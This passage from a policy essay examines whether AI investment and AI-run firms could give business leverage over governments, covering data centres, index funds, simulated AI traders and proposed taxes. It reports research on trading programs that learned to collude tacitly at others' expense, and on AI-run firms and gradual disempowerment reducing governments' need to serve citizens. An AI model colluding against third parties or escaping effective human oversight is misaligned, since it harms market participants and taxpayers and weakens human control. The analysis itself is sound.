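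The increase from $410 billion to $740 billion equals about 1% of American output. If all the extra money bought American goods and labour, it would add about one percentage point to growth. If two-thirds went on imported chips and foreign sites, the rest would add about a third of a point. Even the lower figure would matter to a president facing an election. Share prices also depend on the boom, and a steep fall would reduce tax revenue and spending by rich households.

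Few other countries could gain or lose nearly this much. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a sample of the world's large AI clusters, and China about 15%. These shares are rough because the sample covered only a minority of the total. The same year, researchers at Oxford University found that only about 30 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

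Most governments therefore depend on AI companies mainly as suppliers. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, which later decided to replace the company's office software with a German alternative. A government can also protect itself from losing access to an AI model by downloading it and running it on its own computers, because the developer cannot switch that copy off.

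Even the American government can find it hard to change suppliers quickly. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using AI models from Anthropic, after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to switch, which suggests that they depended on Anthropic in the short term. But other American companies offered competing models, so Anthropic could not use this dependence to make the government accept its terms.

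### Whether the investment has softened regulation

In September 2024, Governor Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A year later he signed a milder law, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Fear of losing the industry may explain the difference, but AI companies had also lobbied against the first bill, and Newsom objected that it regulated models according to their size rather than the risks of their uses.

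In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose laws he considered too burdensome. He argued that differing state rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Fear of losing investment could explain the order, but so could the industry's political influence. AI investors had put more than $100 million into a campaign group that opposed strict state laws, and some of Trump's advisers came from the industry.

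Tax breaks are better evidence that governments compete for AI investment. More than 30 American states exempt data centres from some sales taxes. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, gave up about $930 million this way in its 2023 budget year. The state's auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies receiving the exemption would not have come without it. That share is far higher than the World Bank's surveys of multinationals imply for incentives in developing countries. The estimate is plausible because servers are expensive, companies replace them often, and nearby states offer similar exemptions. But the auditors could not observe what the companies would have done without the exemption.

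Local governments have often resisted data centres because they bring noise, new power lines and demand for water to the area. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large proposed data centre, which would have given the project access to city water. In response, the developer switched to a design that used much less water, but it kept the site outside the city limits, where the council could not stop the project.

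Maine came close to a broader ban in April 2026, when its legislature voted to temporarily halt large new data centres. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, saying she would have signed it if it had exempted a project planned for a former paper mill in Jay, a town that had lost its main employer.

Companies have also made concessions. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and said it would not ask local governments to reduce its property taxes. Three months earlier, it had dropped a project in Caledonia, Wisconsin, because of local opposition. A company that wants to build very quickly needs local permission, which can make it as dependent on a county as the county is on its investment.

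State lawsuits are stronger evidence against a general softening. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, sued it on 14 October over alleged harm to users, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). California sued on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported the state's claim that OpenAI had endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards.

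In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that executives at OpenAI, which has its headquarters in California, had discussed leaving the state if it blocked a planned change to the company's structure. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. The next month the attorney general, Rob Bonta, allowed the change and announced that OpenAI had promised to stay in California. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued it. Bonta may have agreed to the change partly because he feared losing OpenAI. Any such fear did not prevent the lawsuit a year later, though the promise to stay may have made suing easier.

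An attorney general has less to fear from falling investment than a governor, whom voters judge partly on jobs and the budget. Suing a large company can also win an attorney general attention. A state can therefore depend heavily on AI companies and still sue them.

### The next data centre

The owner of a finished data centre can remove the chips, but not the building, the cooling system or the connection to the power grid. A state might therefore tax or regulate existing data centres with little fear that they will leave, as Argentina's government did with soy farmers. The state has the least leverage before construction starts, when the company can still choose between several states.

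Most of the jobs also come during construction. Virginia's auditors reported in 2024 that building a typical data centre employs about 1,500 people at its busiest, but running it takes about 50. A governor who wants to keep construction workers employed needs another project as soon as the first is finished, and the company planning that project will notice how the state treats the existing one.

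A data center's owner keeps some leverage because the computers inside lose value quickly. Suppose a county charges a 4% tax on servers that cost $1 billion. It values them at 50% of their cost in the first year and ten percentage points less each year after. It collects $20 million in the first year but only $4 million in the fifth. To restore the revenue, the county needs the owner to buy new servers and put them in the same building. The owner has good reason to do so because it has already paid for the building and the power connection, but it can wait or send the newest machines elsewhere.

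Companies can also exaggerate how much they will build. In 2025 Ohio's utility regulator made new data centres served by the power company AEP Ohio pay for at least 85% of the electricity they requested, for up to 12 years, even if they used less. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some companies may have gone to other states, but many of the requests were probably speculative, because a developer could previously ask for power at several sites and build at only one. A governor who had counted all 30 gigawatts as future investment would have overestimated what the state could lose.

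In 2017 the electronics manufacturer Foxconn promised Wisconsin a $10 billion factory with 13,000 jobs. The state offered nearly $3 billion in incentives, and local governments bought land and built roads and water pipes. Foxconn never built the factory it had described. In 2021 it agreed to a much smaller plan, with up to $80 million in state tax credits for 1,454 jobs. The state lost relatively little because it had tied most of its money to jobs and investment. But the local governments had already spent their money and had to find another company to use the land. Microsoft later bought much of it for data centres.

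## Studies of investment decisions made by rules and software

Executives at Foxconn and Microsoft chose where to build, but in automated capital allocation, fixed rules or software make investment decisions without a person choosing each one. For example, a savings plan might put 60% of every deposit into shares, whatever the news. If such a rule moves money out of a country after a policy change, the government loses investment even though no investor meant to put pressure on it. Automated investing is therefore the closest thing to a test of whether investors can have leverage over governments without intending to, though people still write the rules.

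### Funds that follow an index

A stock market index is a list of shares with a weight for each, and an index fund buys the shares on the list in those proportions. *Steering capital* (Petry, Fichtner and Heemskerk, 2019) reports that between 2006 and 2018 investors took almost $3.2 trillion out of funds whose managers pick shares and put more than $3.1 trillion into index funds. Three companies, MSCI, S&P Dow Jones Indices and FTSE Russell, have almost 80% of the market for compiling indices.

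MSCI classifies national stock markets as developed, emerging or frontier. Funds worth $1.8 trillion followed its emerging-market indices. If they all copied the index exactly, they would hold $36 billion of shares in a country with a weight of 2%. If MSCI dropped the country, they would have to sell all of those shares, even if every fund manager thought the companies were excellent. But some of these funds pick their own shares and only compare their results with the index, so they could keep part of their holdings.

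In early 2019 MSCI decided to quadruple the weight of shares listed in mainland China in its indexes, which analysts expected to bring in at least $80 billion. Another forecast put the flows from reclassifying emerging markets, including China and Saudi Arabia, at more than $120 billion. Both figures include money from funds that pick their own shares, so only part of it would move automatically.

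A country's classification depends mostly on how easily foreign investors can trade there, and governments have changed policy to qualify. In 2015 Peru's finance minister hurried to New York after rumours that MSCI might downgrade the country from emerging to frontier market. Peru changed its financial regulations and kept its place. The minister acted before any fund had sold, which makes this an anticipated reaction. China seems to have made concessions on foreign access before MSCI admitted Chinese shares, though some observers thought China had also pressured MSCI.

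In 2018 three Indian exchanges stopped supplying data for products traded abroad, because business was moving to Singapore. MSCI warned that this could affect India's classification. The Indian and Singaporean exchanges then worked on a compromise that would route the Singapore trades through a financial centre in India.

MSCI's emphasis on access also means that countries risk losing more investment if they impose capital controls. MSCI removed Malaysia from its main indices after the government imposed controls in 1998, and readmitted it in 2000.

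Fichtner, Heemskerk and Petry argue in *The new gatekeepers of financial claims* that influence over states is shifting from investors to index providers. If so, index funds are an imperfect example of leverage without intent. A fund that copies an index has no choice about selling, but the index provider MSCI chooses the criteria, consults investors about them, and openly warned India.

An index can also discourage a company from leaving a country. In 2018 the consumer goods company Unilever, which had headquarters in both Britain and the Netherlands, planned to keep only the Dutch one. That would have removed it from the FTSE 100, the main index of large British companies, and funds following the index would have had to sell its shares. Investors objected and Unilever dropped the plan.

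### Forced sales after a downgrade

Many bond funds have a mandate, a set of limits agreed with their clients, that excludes bonds rated below "investment grade", the lowest level of which is BBB−. Suppose funds with such mandates hold 30 billion of a government's bonds. They must sell them all if the rating falls one grade from BBB− to BB+, but none if it falls from A to A−, although the government's finances may have worsened by the same amount in each case. Some mandates allow several months for the sales. But other investors can anticipate them and may sell first, so prices can fall before the downgrade.

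In March 2020 Moody's became the last of the three main agencies to cut South Africa below investment grade. The country then lost its place in FTSE Russell's World Government Bond Index, so funds that copied the index had to sell South African government bonds. The effect of these sales is hard to measure because investors were already pulling money out of emerging markets as the pandemic spread.

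### How much investing software does

Algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of the volume of share trading in the United States and other major markets, according to Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, an article for the European Central Bank. Trading volume exaggerates how much capital software controls. A program that buys and sells the same share 50 times a day adds 100 trades, while a pension fund that keeps a share for ten years adds almost none. Software may also be carrying out a person's decision.

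Some funds let AI choose their investments. Slides by the IMF (2025) show that AI-run exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade on a stock exchange, replaced their holdings more than 50 times as fast as other actively managed ones. If an ordinary fund replaced half its holdings in a year, a fund 50 times as fast would replace all of them about every two weeks.

*How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) describes AI systems that read company reports and economic news in real time. It warns that many of them could react to the same information at once and cause a sudden crash.

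### Herding and collusion in simulated markets

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a US Federal Reserve paper, tested whether language models follow the crowd by repeating a 2009 experiment. In the original, 32 finance professionals in London traded an imaginary asset worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or pass. Each sees what earlier traders did and gets a private signal about the asset's value that is right 70% of the time. Traders herd if they ignore their own signal and copy the others.

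Four language models played the game in place of the professionals. In one version, the models followed their own signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In another, where traders could not be sure that there was any news about the asset, the models did so in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. The models let the trading history override their signals in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they traded against the crowd.

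This independence was partly a mistake. In one session, the price had fallen from 50 to about 15 after four sales in a row, which suggested that earlier traders had received bad signals. A model deciding how to act on a bad signal of its own still chose to buy. It valued the asset at 30, based on a 30% chance that it was worth 100, and ignored what the sales implied. When Hansen and Lee told the models when copying others would be profitable, they took more account of the trading history but still tended not to herd.

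However, investors can act alike without copying one another. Suppose the asset is worth 100, and 100 traders each follow a separate signal that is right 70% of the time. About 70 will buy and 30 will sell. If they all follow one shared signal instead, they will all buy or all sell. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate signal and left the effects of shared models and data to other researchers.

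Trading programs can also learn to cooperate at other people's expense. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions, records what each one earned, and repeats the best ones more often. These traders had private information about an asset's value, but competing hard to use it would move the price and reduce their profits. They learned to trade cautiously and earn more, although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

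When there was little random trading in the market, prices could reveal whether anyone had traded aggressively. The programs then traded cautiously most of the time but became aggressive after a large price movement, which made it unprofitable for any one program to abandon caution. When random trading made prices hard to interpret, the programs stayed cautious because of what Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". A few unlucky results led them to give up on aggressive trading, and they did not try it often enough to correct the mistake.

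Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion, by definition, requires a secret agreement. The definition matters in law, because American competition authorities look for communication or shared intent. It matters less to the people who lose money, who could include taxpayers if bond dealers' programs learned not to outbid one another at government auctions and so raised the government's borrowing costs. Dou and colleagues did not simulate such an auction. If dealers' programs did this, Dowding would presumably call the dealers lucky rather than powerful, because none of them had planned it.

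### Runs on funds, banks and currencies

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues studied a run on an investment fund with 50 investors. Thirty AI investors decide at the same time whether to withdraw, and the other 20 always stay. Withdrawing pays 1. Staying pays more if the fund's investments are sound, but less if many others withdraw, because the fund then has to sell assets cheaply. For a moderately sound fund, staying might pay 1.2 if nobody withdraws, 1 if 20 others do, and about 0.79 if all 29 other AI investors do. An investor should stay only if fewer than 20 others are likely to leave. Anand and colleagues say the same reasoning applies to attacks on a currency, such as the one Mitterrand's advisers feared.

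After 500,000 practice rounds, Q-learning investors all made the same choice, withdrawing from weak funds and staying in stronger ones. The language-model investors were copies of one model, DeepSeek's R1, with identical instructions. They agreed about very weak and very strong funds but split over those in between, because some copies predicted that the others would stay and some did not. The copies agreed more when each received a slightly different estimate of the fund's strength, because the estimates helped them predict what the others would do.

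The researchers then added a risk that the fund would fail and pay nothing to those who stayed, while keeping the average payment the same. The language models hardly changed their behaviour, but the Q-learning investors began to withdraw even from funds so sound that staying was best whatever the others did. Each failure reduced a Q-learning program's estimate of the value of staying by 10%. If the estimate started at 1.6, five failures in a row would take it below the 1 that withdrawing pays. The program would then nearly always withdraw, so it would rarely learn that staying was better. Similarly, a minister who drops a tax for fear of losing firms doesn't learn whether they would have stayed.

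Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, used Q-learning programs as speculators in a currency-attack game and ran 1,000 simulations of each version. The programs could settle on attacking together even when they had no information about the economy. In a human experiment that Yang cites, people who knew how much an attack would pay produced a crisis only 12% of the time. The programs also sometimes reacted to irrelevant news. Public information about the economy could make crises less likely but harder to predict, so publishing better figures might only partly help a government.

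*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) uses language models as depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, the Californian bank that failed in March 2023. It calculates that a full run would have left about 93 cents for each dollar deposited. It therefore made sense to run only if others did, and depositors could not tell from the bank's accounts whether others would, so the simulation also models how depositors influence one another.

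### How fast money leaves and how alike the decisions are

Suppose investors hold 100 billion in a country, and a new tax gives each of them a 10% chance of leaving. If thousands of them decide separately, about 10 billion leaves. If they all follow one program that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 90% chance that nothing leaves and a 10% chance that all 100 billion does. The average loss is 10 billion in both cases, but a government with 30 billion in foreign reserves could not cover the loss of all 100 billion. A cautious minister might drop the tax because of that 10% chance. Investors who make similar decisions can therefore have more leverage, even if the average investor is no more likely to leave.

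The speed of an outflow determines how the government can respond. If the 100 billion leaves evenly over 20 weeks, the reserves last six weeks, which gives the government time to borrow abroad, amend the tax or impose capital controls. If it leaves in a morning, only measures already in place can help, such as an automatic halt to trading. During the mini-budget crisis of 2022, the Bank of England had five days before it stepped in. The economist Simon Johnson told American lawmakers that once AI finds a weakness in a bank, deposits could leave in "seconds, not minutes", according to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs*. However, programs that sell quickly can also buy back quickly, and a crash that reverses within an hour hardly affects the government's budget.

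There is some evidence that different models make similar choices. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, found that most of the models they tested preferred the shares of large companies and often kept to their first judgment despite evidence against it. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) reports how much risk three families of models would take under different instructions, with higher scores meaning more risk:

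| Instruction to the model | GPT | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid risk | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Be neutral about risk | 21.7 | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Seek risk | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |

Telling the models to seek risk instead of avoiding it raised their scores by 24 to 30 points, while models given the same instruction differed by at most five points. Two funds that use rival companies' models could therefore behave alike if their clients want the same level of risk. But the scores measure the models' stated attitudes, and their trades might differ more.

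Models may also share mistakes about particular countries. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) describes a finding that models trained in the United States made more optimistic forecasts for Chinese firms because of gaps in their training data. If many investors relied on such models, a country could gain or lose capital for reasons unrelated to its policies, and changing a tax would not correct the models' mistakes.

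### Taxes and factories

Most of these experiments vary prices, news or the soundness of a fund, whereas the finance minister wants to know how investors would respond to a tax. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) comes closer by simulating governments that learn which taxes to set while capital moves between them. But the capital follows a fixed formula, based on Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, in which the outflow depends on how far a country's tax exceeds the average. With a mobility setting of 0.5, for example, a country with 1,000 of capital and a tax five percentage points above the average would lose 0.5 × 5% × 1,000 = 25. The simulation can show how governments might respond to mobile capital, but it can't tell the minister how much capital would leave because of a tax, since the formula assumes that in advance.

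In *LLM Economist* (2025), 100 language-model workers decide how much to work, while a tax planner, also a language model, sets the rate for each American income tax bracket. The simulation has only one country, so workers cannot avoid a tax by leaving.

Laboratory trading is also weak evidence about where companies build factories or data centres. When a foreign fund sells its shares in a Peruvian mine, somebody else buys them. The sale may lower the share price and weaken the currency, but it does not close or move the mine. A company choosing a site has to consider permits, electricity and workers, and cannot recover most of its money if it changes its mind. It also cannot learn by trial and error as the Q-learning investors did, because even a large carmaker builds only a few plants in a decade.

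A more relevant experiment would ask AI models to choose between sites, much as Bauerle Danzman and Slaski asked investment officials to do. Researchers could vary the tax rate and the risk that a future government would raise it, while keeping the electricity supply and the workforce the same. Repeating the experiment with several companies' models would show how much a tax increase affects each model's choice and whether they all reject the same country.

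## Arguments and simulations about firms run by AI

If researchers ran that experiment and every AI model rejected the country with the higher tax, the result would support one step in the argument that AI-run firms could have leverage over governments without lobbying them or wanting anything from them. An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make most of the decisions about investment, location and operations, regardless of who owns it.

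### The argument step by step

The argument is Lindblom's, with software in place of managers. The evidence for its steps is uneven:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Governments need investment and tax revenue | Strong, from budgets, elections and financial crises |
| AI-run firms supply much of both | None yet. This is a forecast |
| Their software favours places with better after-tax returns | Plausible. Human investors do this to some extent, but experiments with AI investors have mostly tested trading |
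| Officials foresee this | Good for human investors, though officials often overestimate the danger |
| Officials therefore drop or soften policies | Good in some cases, but business also loses often |

The firm need not even know that a tax is under discussion, but officials must believe that it would leave.

Human-run firms already meet most of these conditions, so the argument needs a reason why AI would make a difference. One possible reason is that people, like the bakery owner with elderly parents, stay in places for the sake of things other than profit, while a program that maximises after-tax returns has no such ties unless somebody writes them into its instructions. Another is speed.

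### A tax rise and the speed of exit

Suppose firms have capital of 100 in a country and earn 10% a year on it before tax. Abroad they could earn 7.5% after tax. With a 20% tax on profits and no deduction for investment, they keep 8% at home, so they stay, and the government collects 2 a year. If the government then raises the rate to 30%, the firms keep only 7% and would do better abroad.

| Share of capital that leaves | Profit left to tax | Revenue at 30% |
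|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 |
| A tenth | 9 | 2.7 |
| A third | 6.7 | 2 |
| Half | 5 | 1.5 |

The tax rise loses money once more than a third of the capital leaves, and how soon that happens can decide whether a minister goes ahead. If a tenth of the remaining capital leaves each year, revenue is 2.7 after one year, 2.4 after two and 2.2 after three, and it falls below the original 2 only in the fourth. A minister facing an election in eighteen months could spend the extra money and leave the eventual loss to a successor. If software moves half the capital in the first month, with the same tax rates and returns, revenue drops to 1.5 almost at once, and the minister would probably abandon the plan.

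AI could also increase the share of capital that leaves a country by making it cheaper to move. If moving 100 abroad gains a firm only 0.5 a year and costs 2, the firm needs four years to recover the cost and may not bother. If AI cut the cost of finding a site, negotiating contracts and transferring the work to 0.5, the firm would recover it in one year.

### How far AI runs companies today

In June 2026, *Small Business Owners Are Replacing Entire Teams With AI* (Hill 2026) described founders who manage teams of AI agents that oversee their business operations. In July, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil 2026) reported that the startup Skyfall AI planned to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and gradually reduce human involvement in running it. Skyfall announced in November that it had bought three businesses and that its AI system was running them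 autonomously. But it also said that a human owner still sets the direction and makes business-critical decisions, which presumably include where to invest.

Companies run by AI are too small for any finance minister to change a budget to keep them. One worth $1 million that earned 10% of its value a year would pay $25,000 in annual tax at a rate of 25%. Much larger companies use AI heavily, but people still decide where those companies put their factories and data centres.

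In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to change this. They argue that as AI gets better and faster at choosing investments and suppliers, companies that insist on close human oversight will fall behind those that hand over control. They suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI spends without supervision. These figures would be much better evidence than company announcements.

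### States that no longer need their citizens' taxes

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, which covers more than investment, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that needed educated workers to compete economically had a reason to build schools, and one that needed willing soldiers had a reason to extend political rights. If AI did most of the work, a government would collect more of its revenue from the profits of AI systems and would have less reason to invest in people. This change would not require a plot, because companies would adopt AI for profit and states to keep up with their rivals.

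Workers also have some structural power. Nurses, for example, can leave badly paid jobs. If AI replaced them, workers would lose this leverage even if investors gained none.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. These states tax their people lightly, depend on them less, and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Irwin, Wu and Barez make the same comparison in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), and write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for a good deal of public spending. Norway has a lot of oil and has remained a democracy, though it was already a democracy before it found oil. Oil income therefore seems to weaken one reason for governments to serve their citizens,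 but elections and habits can survive without that reason. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI could also automate the police and the army, which would make protest easier to ignore.

The structural power of business differs between oil states and AI-dependent states because an oil field cannot move abroad. When oil prices were high, Indonesia's government needed foreign investors less and tightened its rules on them. A government that depended on taxes from mobile AI-run firms would need its citizens less but investors more. It would resemble an oil state only if it owned the AI systems or could stop their profits from moving abroad.

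AI might also bring in less tax than its share of the economy suggests. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which models European economies, finds that automation raises tax receipts by less than it raises output, because it shifts income from heavily taxed labour to lightly taxed capital. Suppose an economy produces 100. Workers receive 60 and pay a third of it in tax, while owners of capital receive 40 and pay 15%, so the government collects 26. If automation raises output to 150 and all the extra income goes to owners of capital, the government collects 33.5. Its revenue has grown by 29%, while output has grown by 50%. The government would have more money than before, but it might still struggle to pay for public services whose costs rise with the economy.

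### A simulation of which taxes reach AI income

What a government can tax also affects how much it depends on AI firms. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, simulates 2,000 people over 600 periods in a country such as Britain that uses AI and robots owned by foreign companies. The AI owner charges a licence fee above its costs, equal to about 13% of the country's output. Ordinary corporation tax collects almost nothing because companies can deduct the fee from their taxable profits and competition drives the other profits close to zero.

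| Policy | Revenue from business (% of output) | Foreign share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0 | 69% |
| No special tax, with 80% of AI computing abroad | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

The foreign share of the capital grows because the AI owner uses its fees to buy the country's shares. If it took the fees home as goods instead, it would end up owning none of the capital, but the country's output would be about 30% lower.

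The levy applies to AI revenue earned in the country, so moving the servers abroad did not help the owner avoid it. But when Wossnig let the owner shift profits on paper, by booking part of its fee in a low-tax country, tax revenue under a combination of taxes fell from 7.6% of output to 5.3%. If the owner responded to the levy by supplying less AI, output fell by about a fifth, although tax revenue kept rising with the tax rate.

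A government can therefore reduce a firm's structural power by taxing sales instead of production, much as California could limit the exhaust of cars sold there, wherever they were built.

The simulation cannot show whether a government would change its policy, because it doesn't include a minister who anticipates how owners will react. It assumes how strongly owners respond instead of deriving this from decisions made by AI. It also assumes the size of the licence fee, based on the profit margins of dominant companies in other industries.

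Irwin and colleagues propose a different tax on sales. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and AI companies often charge by the token. A 10% token tax would add 10 cents to a bill of $1. It would be charged in the customer's country, so running the model elsewhere would not avoid it. But the tax would cover only final consumers, so an AI-run firm would pay no tax on tokens it bought to choose its next factory site. A company could also avoid the tax by running a downloaded model on its own computers, unless the government found a way to monitor them.

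Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the United States or China could force smaller countries to drop such a tax, and suggest that groups of countries adopt it together. Canada dropped its digital services tax under this kind of pressure.

### A corporate form for AI agents

Company law is written for firms run by people. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be human. Wyoming and Tennessee, however, recognise organisations that software can govern under agreed rules. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which AI systems would run and people would own.

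An A-corp could own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued. A register would list its human owners, and the company could act only with a secure digital certificate. The AI in charge could give other AI systems limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. Arbel and colleagues want the law eventually to require AI agents to act in public only through an A-corp, so that a victim of fraud or an accident would know whom to sue. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) also favours tying AI to accountable legal entities over treating machines as persons.

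The A-corp proposal could weaken the structural power of business in some ways and strengthen it in others. With a register, a government would know how many AI-run firms it had and who owned them, which would make their taxes easier to collect. But Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps that waste money to fail, leaving those that protect their resources and respond rationally to incentives. They see this as an advantage, because such a company would avoid harming people if it had to pay damages. It would probably also avoid a country that raised its taxes. If countries recognised one another's A-corps, as Arbel and colleagues suggest, the company could also change its legal home easily.

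Arbel and colleagues answer the worry about gradual disempowerment by pointing out that someone will receive the profits of automation, quite possibly a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only after it had earned a good record. These policies are sensible, but each might reduce investment, so a government that depended on A-corps might be afraid to adopt them. The proposal is safer if governments set the taxes and limits before they depend on the companies.

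### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is that human owners would still hold the power, and AI-run firms would just be a new way for them to exercise it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points out that private firms make many of the most important decisions about advanced AI, including what to build and when to release it. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, warn that whoever controls AI infrastructure that governments depend on could dictate terms to them. They note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

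This is right as long as the owners are able and willing to overrule the software. In the tax example, an owner who ordered the software to stay would give up half a percentage point a year. A rich owner might do that for a home country, but a fund competing for savers' money would find it hard. Owners can therefore keep the legal right to decide but seldom use it.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and argue that some AI systems should count as actors in society alongside people, states and enterprises. They base this on what the systems do, leaving aside whether the systems are conscious. A minister worried about revenue does not need to decide whether an AI system that moves money is an actor or a tool, because the loss is the same in both cases.

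States have strong powers of their own, since they can tax AI-run firms, require licences, buy shares in them or switch them off. Shares are useful because they pay a government wherever the firm invests. The government in the example would still receive 1.5 a year if it owned a fifth of the firms and all their capital moved abroad. But owning shares would also give it a new reason to protect the firms' profits. If a government switches a firm off, it loses all the revenue it would lose if the firm left, so the threat is credible mainly against a firm that is dangerous or easy to replace.

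These powers also vary between states. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains, explains that a country with a near-monopoly on a vital input can deny it to others by refusing an export licence. Few countries are in that position. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that states have an incentive to remove obstacles for AI companies that increase national power, so the governments most able to restrain these companies may be reluctant to do so. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that AI companies will also lobby against restraint, which would add instrumental power to any structural power they had.

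An AI-run firm that owns its computing sites cannot move them abroad in a month, which is a good objection to the most dramatic version of the speed argument. A firm that rents computing power can move its work to another country much faster, and an owner can leave gradually by not replacing equipment. In Wossnig's simulation, computing equipment loses 18% of its value each year and robots lose 5%. If owners stopped replacing them, a third of the computing capital would be gone in just over two years, and a third of the robots in about eight. The tax rise in the example would therefore start losing money after about two years if the capital were computers. The losses would start after the minister's election in eighteen months, but soon enough to matter to a government planning for a full term.

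A government could instead require investment software to ignore certain policies, such as a higher minimum wage or stricter safety rules. Compliance would be easier to check than with a board of directors, because an inspector could run the program twice, changing only the minimum wage, and see whether it picked a different site. But the program could still respond to these policies indirectly, for example by avoiding places where similar factories had recently made less money. A foreign firm could also ignore the rule unless it needed something from the country, such as access to customers, so the idea is most promising for countries with large markets.

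Finally, cheap AI labour may make any one investor replaceable. If software can set up and run a company at little cost, a government that loses one AI-run firm can attract or create another. In Wossnig's simulation, strong competition between AI providers cut the foreign share of capital from 69% towards zero, although it also left almost no licence fee to tax. Being replaceable weakens a single firm's power over the government, but if the replacements use similar software, they may all reject the same tax. The government may also be short of chips, electricity or money, which cheap labour does not supply.

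AI-run firms might have less leverage than ordinary ones because they employ fewer people. Voters punish a government when a plant closes and thousands lose their jobs. If a plant without workers closes, the government loses tax revenue, but most voters may not notice unless that revenue paid for their pensions or a basic income. The leverage of AI-run firms would therefore depend a great deal on how governments supported people whose work AI had replaced.

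### Who would hold the leverage

The answer depends on how much control people keep over the firm's decisions:

| Situation | Who decides where to invest | Who holds the leverage |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises human managers | Managers | Owners and managers, as today |
| AI decides for human owners | Software that the owners can overrule | Owners, even if they never hear about the decision |
| AI-run firms reinvest with no effective owner | Software | The firm, if it has preferences of its own. Otherwise nobody |

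When AI only advises, the government can still negotiate with managers, who may care about their reputation or their home town. But if hundreds of boards ask the same model where to build, its developer gains some influence over all of them, much as MSCI influences funds that follow its indices.

When AI runs a firm for human owners, the owners benefit from a tax cut that they may not know about. This is still leverage by Abizadeh's test, because the outcome would change if the owners wanted something else and told the AI. The government can also ask the owners to overrule the AI, which is easier with one billionaire than with a million people whose pensions are in the same fund.

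A firm could end up without an effective owner in several ways. Its shares might be spread among people who never vote, or companies might own one another in a circle. The human owner listed in the A-corp register might also leave everything to the AI because the profits kept growing. Such firms could become a larger part of the economy by paying out less of their profits. At a return of 7.5% a year, a firm that reinvests everything doubles its capital in just under ten years, while one that pays half its profits to owners takes about nineteen.

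If an AI-run firm had no preferences, its leverage would resemble that of the market Lindblom described as a prison, which constrains governments although nobody runs it. A minister would have no owner to persuade, embarrass or tax personally, but no owner would donate to the minister's opponents, and few people would object if the state took the firm over. The main obstacle to a takeover would be that other AI-run firms might respond by investing elsewhere.
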